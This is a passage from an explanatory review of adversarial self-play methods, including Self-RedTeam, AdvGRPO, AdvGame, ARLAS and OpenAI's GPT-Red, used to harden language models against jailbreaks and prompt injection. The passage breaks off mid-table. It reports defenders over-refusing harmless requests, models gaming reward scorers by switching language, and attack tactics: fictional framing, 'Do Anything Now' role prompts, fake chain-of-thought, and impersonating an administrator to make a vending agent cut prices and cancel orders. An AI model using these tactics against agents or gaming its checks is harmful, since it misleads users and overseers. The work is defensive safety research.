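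The researchers also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a frozen defender wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86% of its attacks. No single tactic appeared in more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks. The researchers then calculated the effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution in bits. Four tactics used equally often would give 4. The effective number was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the other attacker.

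The likely reason, as in Active Attacks, is that old attacks stop earning reward. But five tactics account for nearly all the self-play attacks, so most of the 35 tactics are almost unused. *GPT-Red* describes self-play on a much larger scale.

### Safer than training the defender alone?

With self-play, the share of plain harmful requests that drew a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 fell by 95%, from 6.3% to 0.3%. Training only the defender on a fixed set of requests also reached 0.3%. On four sets of disguised requests, which are a harder test, self-play cut attack success by 33% to 68% for the ordinary Llama model and the two smaller Qwen models.

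The next table shows the share of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak that drew a harmful reply from each of the four smaller models. "Chat examples" refers to additional supervised training on ordinary conversations.

| Model | Before training | Defender only | Self-play | Defender only, with chat examples | Self-play, with chat examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 68.1% | 51.0% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
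| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 59.4% | 31.8% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 34.5% | 14.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1% | 69.5% | 53.6% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

Self-play did better than defender-only training in every row, with or without the chat examples, but about half of these requests still worked against the two Qwen models after the full procedure. The paper's abstract gives a 65.5% improvement on this test, which matches the abliterated model's drop from 69.5% with defender-only training and no chat examples to 24.0% with self-play and chat examples. When both methods use the chat examples, the improvement is 44%.

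The advantage is less consistent on attacks from other sources. One test uses "Do Anything Now" prompts, in which people tell the model to play a character without rules, and another uses attacks prepared for the HarmBench test set. When training included chat examples, the self-play and defender-only results for the three ordinary models in the table were within 1.5 percentage points of each other on both tests, and self-play was slightly worse in five of the six comparisons. Without chat examples, self-play was better in five of the six.

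The comparison also leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain. The fixed training set consisted of plain requests, so the defender-only models apparently never trained on disguised ones. Some of self-play's advantage may therefore come from training on disguised requests rather than from having an opponent that improves. A defender trained on the many existing disguised requests in WildJailbreak would have been a more informative comparison.

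Self-play did better than two other kinds of defence on some measures and worse on others. After latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of its input, only 1% of "Do Anything Now" prompts succeeded against Llama 3.1, compared with 21% after self-play with chat examples. But the model answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in a standard test of over-refusal, while the self-play model answered 95%. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers, allowed 5% of the "Do Anything Now" prompts. They also allowed 31% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19% for self-play. They preserved Llama's helpfulness well but had almost no effect on Qwen.

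### Reasoning and over-refusal

To test the value of private reasoning, Liu and colleagues repeated self-play without it. The ordinary Llama defender became much more cautious. It gave harmful replies to 2.4% of the disguised harmful requests, down from 14.0% with reasoning, but it answered only 53% of the disguised harmless ones, down from 85%. The abliterated copy changed in the same way. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the reasoning made little difference to either figure. Because the experiment removed the reasoning altogether, it can't show whether *hiding* it from the other player matters.

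The full method still caused some over-refusal. The abliterated Llama answered 99% of the disguised harmless requests before training and 81% after self-play with chat examples. The ordinary Llama's rate fell from 98% to 94%, and the rates for the two smaller Qwen models fell by one to three percentage points.

### What happens to conversation

The game's rewards do not depend on the quality of an answer. The defender gets the same +2 for a one-word reply to a harmless request as for a careful explanation, if WildGuard classifies the reply as harmless and not a refusal. After self-play, the abliterated Llama's answers on a conversation test were a quarter of their former length.

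The supplementary supervised training addresses this. Liu and colleagues collected 30,000 harmless prompts and had the original model answer them, then write out reasoning that could have led to each answer. During self-play, the model also learns to imitate these examples. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2 and give the percentage of comparisons, adjusted for answer length, in which a language model prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4o's.

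| Model | Before training | Self-play | Self-play, with chat examples | Defender only, with chat examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.1 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.4 | 20.7 | 34.9 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 19.2 | 10.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 |

Self-play alone lowered every model's score by between a quarter and almost half. Adding the chat examples fully restored the scores of the two Qwen models and partly restored those of the Llama models, but it also reversed some of the safety gains. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success on WildJailbreak was 32% without the chat examples and 49% with them.

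The damage was more lasting on a test of precise instructions, such as length limits or required keywords. The largest Qwen model followed 80% of these prompts before training, 69% after self-play and 74% with the chat examples added. Llama 3.1 fell from 77% to 55% after self-play, but scored 69% with the chat examples. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than two points in all five models.

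### When the two roles share a network

Every update to the attacker also changes the defender, because they are the same network. When an attack succeeds, training makes the attacking request more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these two changes conflict, leaving both roles mediocre and the defender with too little pressure to improve. The mathematics alone doesn't prove this, because the two changes concern different texts written under different instructions, and a large network may be able to learn both. Training separate add-on weights for each role avoids the problem by design. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that, in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured directions of the two updates conflict when the roles share weights but are unrelated when each role has its own.

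Liu and colleagues saw one clear case of interference between the two roles, in which the attacker sometimes refused to write attacks, presumably because the defender's caution had spread to it. Ordinary Llama 3.1 refused for 25% of its seeds, and in one run it declined to rewrite a harmless history question. The abliterated copy refused 7% of the time and the Qwen models about 0.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's existing tendency to over-refuse, and point out that its defender became safer anyway. They also consider the refusals a safety feature, because a released model that has practised writing attacks could be misused.

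Two later papers report weaker results for Self-RedTeam than its developers did, one by La Malfa and colleagues and the other, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025). Both propose separate weights for the attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues also dispute that the game should be zero-sum.

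## Two models trained against each other: AdvGRPO and AdvGame

When the attacker and defender have separate networks, training one no longer changes the other. But one side can get so far ahead that neither has anything left to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method meant to keep the two in balance. It trains both models with GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues at Meta had found unstable for this purpose. Their method, AdvGame, instead trains the models on comparisons between pairs of outputs. Both teams used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a defender, as Liu and colleagues had for Self-RedTeam. That makes the three methods easier to compare, although the teams measured safety in different ways.

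### Learning from a group of attempts

GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. In AdvGRPO, the task is a harmful objective from a public list called AdvBench. The attacker writes eight prompts for one objective, the defender answers each prompt, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

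With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, each failure gets about −0.58 and the success gets +1.73, as in the Self-RedTeam example. A success counts more when it is rarer, so a single success in a group of eight gets +2.65.

If all four attacks fail, the attacker gets four equal rewards and learns nothing from them. The defender's reward on harmful objectives is one minus the attack score, so it gets four equal rewards of 1 and also stops improving, even if untried attacks would still work.

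### Why the attacker trains first

If an untrained attacker succeeds 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success. If it succeeds half the time, fewer than 1% of groups will have eight equal rewards. Graded scores help little if the defender refuses outright. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks.

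The attacker therefore trains alone for 200 steps before co-training begins. Its target in this stage is a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because attacks learned against a fairly strong model also worked better on other models. Co-training then pairs the trained attacker with an ordinary defender. The defender loses often at first, so the groups contain both successes and failures.

A developer could try to skip the first stage by using a model that someone has already modified not to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several such models against GPT-4.1. The table gives the share of HarmBench objectives on which the attack succeeded.

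| Attacker | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen2.5 14B | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | 6.5% | 11.5% |

Qwen without refusals did slightly worse than the ordinary version. A model that will write any attack still has to learn which attacks work. Training alone can also overcome refusals. Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, at first mostly declined to write attacks and succeeded on 0.5% of objectives, but after training it succeeded on 71%.

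The attackers in the last column read each reply before writing their next message. A competing method, SEMA, writes the whole series of messages in advance. SEMA did slightly better on AdvBench (92.5% against 90.0%), which supplied training objectives for both methods, but worse on HarmBench (84.5% against 91.0%). This suggests that reacting to the target helps with unfamiliar objectives. However, the defenders in AdvGRPO's main results trained only against single-message attackers, so their training didn't include gradual escalation.

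### Separate scores and safeguards

The judge during training is GPT-4.1. It rates each answer from 0 to 10 on how closely it does what the objective asked (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack score is

a · (c + d) / 200

An answer that ignores the objective scores zero, however harmful or detailed it is. A second score, with half the weight, rates the attacker's prompt for faithfulness to the objective, use of the assigned strategy, and coherence. This score gives the attacker a training signal even when every attack fails. Reasoning models get a third score for their private reasoning, which is zero if that reasoning leads them to decide against attacking.

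Adding the attack and prompt scores together before comparing attempts can hide the attempt that matters most. Suppose four prompts get attack scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and prompt scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Only the fourth made any progress against the defender. With half weight on the prompt score, the totals are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The fourth total is below the average of 0.275, so training would make that prompt less likely.

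AdvGRPO instead calculates a separate advantage for each score and then adds the advantages.

| Prompt | From attack score | From prompt score | Combined, with half weight on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.08 |
| 2 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.08 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −1 | +1.23 |

The fourth prompt now gets the strongest encouragement. A final step rescales the results across the whole batch.

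The two models take turns learning for ten steps while the other is frozen. In each batch, half of the defender's requests are attacks and half are harmless. On harmless requests, the defender's reward is its relevance score multiplied by its detail score, so it would lose that reward by refusing everything. Each request to the defender has only one kind of score, so normalising the scores separately presumably matters mostly for the attacker.

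Bullwinkel and colleagues also block some simple kinds of reward hacking. In long conversations, the attacker tends to write the harmful answer itself instead of asking for it, so the training program sets the prompt score to zero if the message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists. The defender can confuse the judge by changing language, so it gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, though this rule would miss a switch to French. Different judges score the final tests, so a trick learned against GPT-4.1 is less likely to pass for real improvement.

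### AdvGame's preference pairs

AdvGame avoids numerical rewards because, according to Paulus and colleagues, language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a harmful or harmless request. A judge checks that each keeps the original meaning.
2. The defender writes two replies to each version.
3. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, and the defender learns from the choice.
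4. The judge compares the two attacks, using the better reply to each, and the attacker learns from that choice.

Both models learn by direct preference optimisation. The method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Solving it for the reward gives

R(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given request, so it cancels when the judge compares two of them. If preferences follow the same rule as in RLHF, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

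σ(β · log(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − β · log(π(y₂)/π0(y₂)))

where σ is now the logistic function. Training adjusts the policy to make the judge's actual choices more probable under this formula. If the policy doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, then with AdvGame's β of 0.1 the formula's prediction rises only from 50% to about 53%, so there is still a strong incentive to move further.

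The defender can learn from a pair of replies even when both are safe, because the judge is instructed to rate a bare refusal below a reply that withholds the dangerous part but offers related, harmless information. Self-RedTeam's rewards, by contrast, favour the bare refusal.

Paulus and colleagues also reject Self-RedTeam's zero-sum rewards because they make the attacker's job too easy. A zero-sum attacker would win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. In AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender fully answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. *MAGIC* (2026) describes another co-training method, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites requests and a defender model learns to recognise and refuse them.

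### Comparing the defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues list all three methods in one table, but they measured only AdvGRPO and the original Qwen model themselves. They took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues, whose tests gave quite different results for the same original model. The table below therefore includes both sets of results for that model. Lower is better in the first four rows, which give attack success rates, and higher is better in the rest.

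| | Original, Microsoft's tests | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Original, Meta's tests | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| "Do Anything Now" | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
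| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 31.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO cut attack success on HarmBench and WildJailbreak by about 75%, with almost no loss of general ability. Both methods reached 4.7% attack success on HarmBench, but AdvGame started from a higher rate, so its reduction was 85%. AdvGame also made the larger proportional reduction on the other three safety tests. AdvGRPO's apparent lead on XSTest, which checks for over-refusal, is mostly due to the difference in measurement. Compared with the original model in the same tests, AdvGame lost about one percentage point and AdvGRPO lost none or two.

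The two sets of figures differ partly because Meta counted only disguised prompts on HarmBench and WildGuardTest and used GPT-4o as the judge, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each test. Mixing the figures makes Self-RedTeam look especially weak, because it then seems to have lowered the HarmBench rate only from 18.8% to 16.8%. In Meta's tests it lowered the rate by 47%, similar to the 42% reduction (from 27.8% to 16.1%) that Liu and colleagues had reported. The two teams also roughly agree about WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

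On the "Do Anything Now" prompts, Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39% to 22%, while Paulus and colleagues found no change. Both tested the same released Qwen model, so the difference must come from how they tested it, perhaps from their choice of judge. For Llama 3.1, Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy of Self-RedTeam. Attack success against it on WildJailbreak fell by 80%, but its conversation score fell by more than half. Liu and colleagues had reported a 79% fall in attack success without their supplementary chat examples and a 68% fall with them, so Paulus and colleagues may have left those examples out.

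AdvGame also had far more computing time. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours, while Self-RedTeam's runs took at most 16 chip-hours. AdvGame's advantage may therefore not come entirely from preference pairs or separate networks.

Paulus and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam and AdvGame against attacks that adapt to the finished model. In two of these, PAIR and TAP, a language model revises its prompt after each failure. PAIR and TAP succeeded on 45% and 49% of HarmBench objectives against the original Qwen model, 37% and 40% against Self-RedTeam, and 7% and 10% against AdvGame. A third method, GCG, uses the target's internal calculations to find strings of gibberish. It succeeded against AdvGame 25% of the time, though Paulus and colleagues had not trained AdvGame to resist such strings. In Liu and colleagues' test of Self-RedTeam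 on the same Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell further, from 30.5% to 18.5%.

### How much the opponent contributes

AdvGRPO's defender became safer when it trained against the larger attacker, especially on WildJailbreak. However, it also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 89% instead of 96%. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

In a separate experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the training three times with the full method and three times with each of three parts removed. One variant added the scores before calculating advantages, another alternated between the models every step instead of every ten, and the third started with an untrained attacker. The table shows the average attack success rate and the standard deviation between runs.

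| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 1.9% ± 0.6 |
| Scores added first | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 | 2.1% ± 1.4 |
| Turns of one step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 | 1.9% ± 0.5 |
| Untrained attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 3.1% ± 2.2 |

The full method had the lowest average on every test, though it tied on one. But with three runs each, chance could explain most of the differences. For example, starting with an untrained attacker raised the WildJailbreak rate by 10 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference was also about 10 points. The evidence is consistent with the argument for training the attacker first but doesn't establish it.

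All the variants trained stably, so the experiment does not explain why Paulus and colleagues had trouble with GRPO. Their GRPO version of AdvGame still reduced the WildJailbreak rate for Qwen from 70% to 22%, although its rewards fluctuated widely. With Llama, it produced an extremely cautious defender that gave harmful replies to 1.5% of disguised harmful requests but answered only 46% of the harmless ones. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning or rewards might have helped.

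The AdvGame paper also tested how much the method gains from an attacker that keeps improving. In one run, the attacker learned to write in the required format but got no reward for successful attacks.

| AdvGame with Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
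| Both models learn only from their latest outputs | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The improving attacker halved the WildJailbreak rate, but most of the fall from 69.6% happened without it. Larger effects came from two less obvious choices, judging replies in pairs and generating the training text with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. A developer could use both without co-training.

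### Practising against earlier attackers

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may forget how to handle earlier ones, and the two models can then cycle through the same strategies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, address this problem with a system called ARLAS. It trains an AI agent to use web pages while an attacker inserts prompt injections meant to make the agent reveal a user's private information.

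ARLAS saves a copy of the attacker after each round of training. In every practice task, the agent faces a copy chosen at random from all those saved so far. But the attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it can't earn rewards with tricks that work only on older versions. Both models learn by GRPO, and both begin by imitating successful examples from larger models, because otherwise they would rarely succeed. AdvGRPO trains the attacker first for a similar reason.

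If the agent leaks information, the attacker earns +1 and the agent −1. If the agent completes its task, these rewards are reversed. If it fails or runs out of time, both get −1. The researchers call the game zero-sum, but it isn't, because both players lose a point in that last case. This shared penalty means the attacker isn't rewarded for merely disrupting the task, much as AdvGame doesn't reward its attacker for causing gibberish.

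On unfamiliar web tasks of the kind used in training, the ARLAS agent resisted attacks better than agents trained by the other methods. The evidence from AgentDojo, a separate test with different tasks and attacks, is much weaker. ARLAS lowered the attack success rate of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 6.3% to 5.4%, while a version trained only against the latest attacker had a rate of 6.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against earlier attackers as well is critical, but SPAG, a method that did not use them, also reached 5.4%. With a Qwen model, ARLAS lowered the rate from 1.6% to 1.4%. Both models resisted most of these attacks before training, so there was little room to improve.

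### One story told many ways

AdvGRPO does not save earlier attackers, and its attackers tend to collapse. Most of their prompts present the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies on attackers trained alone against GPT-4.1. The first was an entropy bonus based on PISmith's, applied to the opening words of each prompt. At a moderate setting, it made the wording somewhat more varied but reduced attack success from 84% to 73%. The attacker sometimes presented its request as part of a documentary or a training course, but this was still a harmless-sounding excuse for the same question. Increasing the bonus by 50% made the prompts incoherent. The second remedy, OPEFO, adjusts the training so that entropy stays roughly constant. It kept attack success at 84%, but the prompts were about as repetitive as before. Both methods encourage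 variety in word choice, which an attacker can achieve while still writing about a fictional hacker every time.

The narrow range of attacks may explain AdvGRPO's weakest safety result. "Do Anything Now" prompts still succeeded 24% of the time, only 39% less often than before training. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers measured variety in attackers trained alone, not alongside a defender. However, they stopped co-training once the attack score leveled off, to keep the defender from overfitting to a narrow set of attacks.

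AdvGame has a similar weakness with Llama 3.1, where it reduced the success rate of these prompts only from 49% to 42%. In the same comparison, just 1% of the prompts succeeded against the closely related Llama 3 with circuit breakers, though that model answered only 48% of harmless disguised requests, compared with 70% for AdvGame. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding the attacker for new strategies or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training, but have not tested either idea.

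## GPT-Red: OpenAI's attacker for its own models

Self-RedTeam, AdvGRPO and AdvGame were experiments on small models. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker trained with roughly as much compute as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main GPT-5 models. OpenAI gave no exact figure but called this the largest published reinforcement learning run for safety. GPT-Red mostly looks for prompt injections, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, the flagship model it released that summer.

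Prompt injection has become more serious as chatbots have turned into agents that read web pages, emails and files written by strangers. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025) and that it was investing in automated red teaming, reinforcement learning and fast responses to new attacks. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, human testers find useful attacks, but too few to train a model to be robust.

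OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. The system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and tool output. A direct injection is a message in the chat that tries to override a higher-ranked instruction. An indirect injection is hidden in material that an agent reads while working.

### What the attacker may change and see

For indirect injections, GPT-Red may edit one tool response or a small set of files that the defender uses in its task. For example, it can replace one result of a web search, or alter a downloaded market report that the defender is using to make slides. It can't edit files with special authority, such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. These limits match what an outsider could do. A criminal may control the text of a web page, for instance, but not how the defender's search tool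 works.

Before writing an attack, GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the response or file. It can also test attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the defender did, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words. It never sees the defender's weights.

OpenAI's researchers designed this threat model to represent a realistic attacker. The limits on editing are realistic, but GPT-Red gets more feedback than most outsiders would. Someone who plants an injection on a web page seldom knows what the user has asked for and usually can't watch the same agent react to earlier drafts. The extra feedback helps a developer find weaknesses before anyone else does, but it also means that GPT-Red's success rates are not estimates of how often real attackers would succeed.

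### Practising on the defender

GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal where it can write files and run programs. The other takes a file containing a draft attack, inserts the attack into the task, runs the defender from that point and returns the result with feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It submits a final version when it finishes revising or time runs out.

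The researchers first measured how much revising attacks helps without any training. They gave a frozen model, one without the usual training to refuse, a fixed number of calls to a defender. The model either wrote a separate attack for each call or revised its attack after seeing each result. Both approaches broke the defender on more tasks as the number of calls grew, but revising worked better, especially with many calls.

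Training added to this advantage. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI trained it from, when both made the same number of calls. It also tended to make more calls. Sometimes it wrote programs to test many variations at once. In one task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly splitting the possible numbers into groups and working out which group contained the right one.

### The training loop

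Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the response to a tool call, and a goal that suits the task, such as sending a password-like key to an outside address. It also gives GPT-Red the information that the threat model allows.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The program discards all the trials.
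4. The program checks that the attack is valid. If it isn't, GPT-Red's reward is zero.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue from there.
6. It calculates the rewards. GPT-Red earns its reward by achieving the goal, and the defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

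The check in step 4 uses ordinary programs and language models. For example, it may require an attack to keep the format of a real tool response or to stay under a certain length. Without this check, GPT-Red could earn rewards by editing things that no real attacker controls.

A reward of zero is enough to discourage rule-breaking, as long as another attempt succeeds within the rules. Suppose GPT-Red makes four attempts at a task. One is a valid success, one succeeds by breaking the rules, and two fail. If the program didn't check for rule-breaking, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and under RLOO each success would get an advantage of +⅔. With the check, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The valid success gets +1, and the rule-breaking attack gets −⅓, the same as the two failed attempts.

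The check doesn't prevent all reward hacking, because the attacker can also exploit the scoring. In one direct-injection task, the system message banned emojis and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The researchers say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. These successes expose a badly written rule or a scoring fault, not a security weakness in the model. OpenAI still uses a set of these edge cases as one of its tests of GPT-5.6, so a better score on that test is weak evidence of better security.

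### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

OpenAI already had a large stock of tasks for teaching its models to browse the web, write code and use other software. The researchers turned these into tests by interrupting the defender partway through a task and letting GPT-Red edit something the defender was about to read. As OpenAI adds tasks to teach new skills, it can convert them too.

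In most of the indirect-injection environments, GPT-Red can edit one of four things: a website the defender visits, an email or calendar entry it opens through a connected service, the output of a function a software developer supplied, or the files and tool responses in a coding project. Direct injections use simpler tasks, in which a higher-ranking message sets rules such as never revealing a PIN. GPT-Red writes a lower-ranking message, and a program checks whether the defender broke a rule.

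For attacks through images, GPT-Red has an image generator and must submit a picture. It might alter an advertisement in a screenshot or a scanned page in a set of documents. A picture that replaces one the defender needs must keep the facts required for the user's task. Otherwise the defender would fail for lack of information, and the test wouldn't measure whether it could resist the attack.

The jailbreak environments use a graded score for how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI's filters reject any attack that already contains the forbidden content and only asks the defender to translate or reformat it, since the answer would tell the user nothing new. AdvGRPO had a similar problem, because its attackers tended to write the harmful material themselves. OpenAI's filters also reject attacks that don't look like plausible conversations.

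### Why one defender led to collapse

In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders helped, particularly when each was good at resisting different attacks.

Suppose there are three defenders, and each fails 60% of the time against a different kind of attack and never against the other two kinds. An attacker that trains against only the first defender can earn an average reward of 0.6 by always using the same kind of attack. If it faces all three equally often, the same strategy earns only 0.2. To get back to 0.6, it has to learn all three kinds and work out which one the current defender is vulnerable to. GPT-Red can do this because it can try out attacks before submitting one. Training against several defenders encourages varied attacks only if the defenders have different weaknesses, because the attacker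 could still rely on a single attack that worked on all three.

The researchers tested the idea by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks that had succeeded against each defender on the other eight. These attacks often failed, and the researchers concluded that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because an attack can also fail on a second model because of a detail of its wording, even when the underlying strategy is the same.

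For the full run, the defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The researchers say that the finished GPT-Red varies its attacks even within one task, and that users can steer it towards a strategy with a few examples. They base this on reading the attacks, but describing and counting the strategies, as He and colleagues do, would be a stricter test.

ARLAS saved earlier attackers to keep its agent from forgetting old attacks. OpenAI uses a population of defenders, which encourages the attacker to keep more than one kind of attack.

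### Later attackers against earlier defenders

The researchers tested whether the attacker and defender were only learning to beat each other's latest versions. They saved copies of both throughout a training run and matched attackers and defenders from different stages. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, and the earliest attackers did poorly. If the attacker had only been adapting to the latest defender, some later copies should have lost the ability to beat earlier defenders.

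Attackers trained against a frozen defender did better against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to collapse.

During co-training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped when the defender learned to resist the current attacks and recovered when the attacker found new ones. Early in training, the attacks were crude attempts to cancel previous instructions, and more elaborate kinds appeared only later.

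The researchers then compared three ways of producing attacks to train a defender: a frozen language model that wrote each attack without practice, the same frozen model allowed to practise on the defender, and self-play. Self-play improved the defender fastest and left it the most robust. This is better evidence for self-play than the comparison in the Self-RedTeam paper, because all three defenders trained on attacks.

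These controlled experiments used a smaller GPT-5 model and only direct injections, so they don't show how much self-play contributed to GPT-Red's skill at indirect injection. Steady improvement in the attacker also doesn't show that the defender has almost no weaknesses left.

### Results against people and an untrained model

The *GPT-Red* announcement reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for the human testers. OpenAI had not used these scenarios or their goals to train GPT-Red. The target was GPT-5.1, which dates from before OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

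In a footnote, the researchers warn that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than human testers in general. The competition used preset scenarios, whereas people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never generate.

The same test shows how much of the advantage came from practising on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could query the defender, even though nobody had trained it to attack, and GPT-Red did better still.

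A comparison on a coding agent separates the effects of training and practice more clearly. In each of ten new tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make OpenAI's Codex agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, leak data. Both attackers had the same tools and could move between tasks, applying what they had learned on one to the next. The researchers ran each attacker three times. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. In this case, training mattered mainly on the tasks that GPT-5.5 could not solve with the same tools.

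The researchers also tried GPT-Red on a working business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had set up a vending machine in OpenAI's office with an AI agent called Vendy in charge. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a close simulation, where it could see the agent's actions. It then sent its attack to the real agent and achieved all three of its goals:

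- cutting the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50;
- getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancelling another customer's order.

The attack used false information to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement. The case shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real agent. Many attackers would lack such an accurate simulation, although they could build one for an agent that runs on publicly available software.

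GPT-Red's predecessors had also found a class of attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", in which the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the text as its own.

### What training on the attacks did for GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red through self-play, OpenAI had it write injections for the environments used to train GPT-5.6 and mixed these with the model's other training tasks. OpenAI thus used the simpler method of collecting attacks and training a new model on them, rather than including GPT-5.6 among the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play.

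The results for GPT-5.6 range from almost no failures to nearly half:

| Test | Attacks used | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | All of GPT-Red's attempts | 0.05% |
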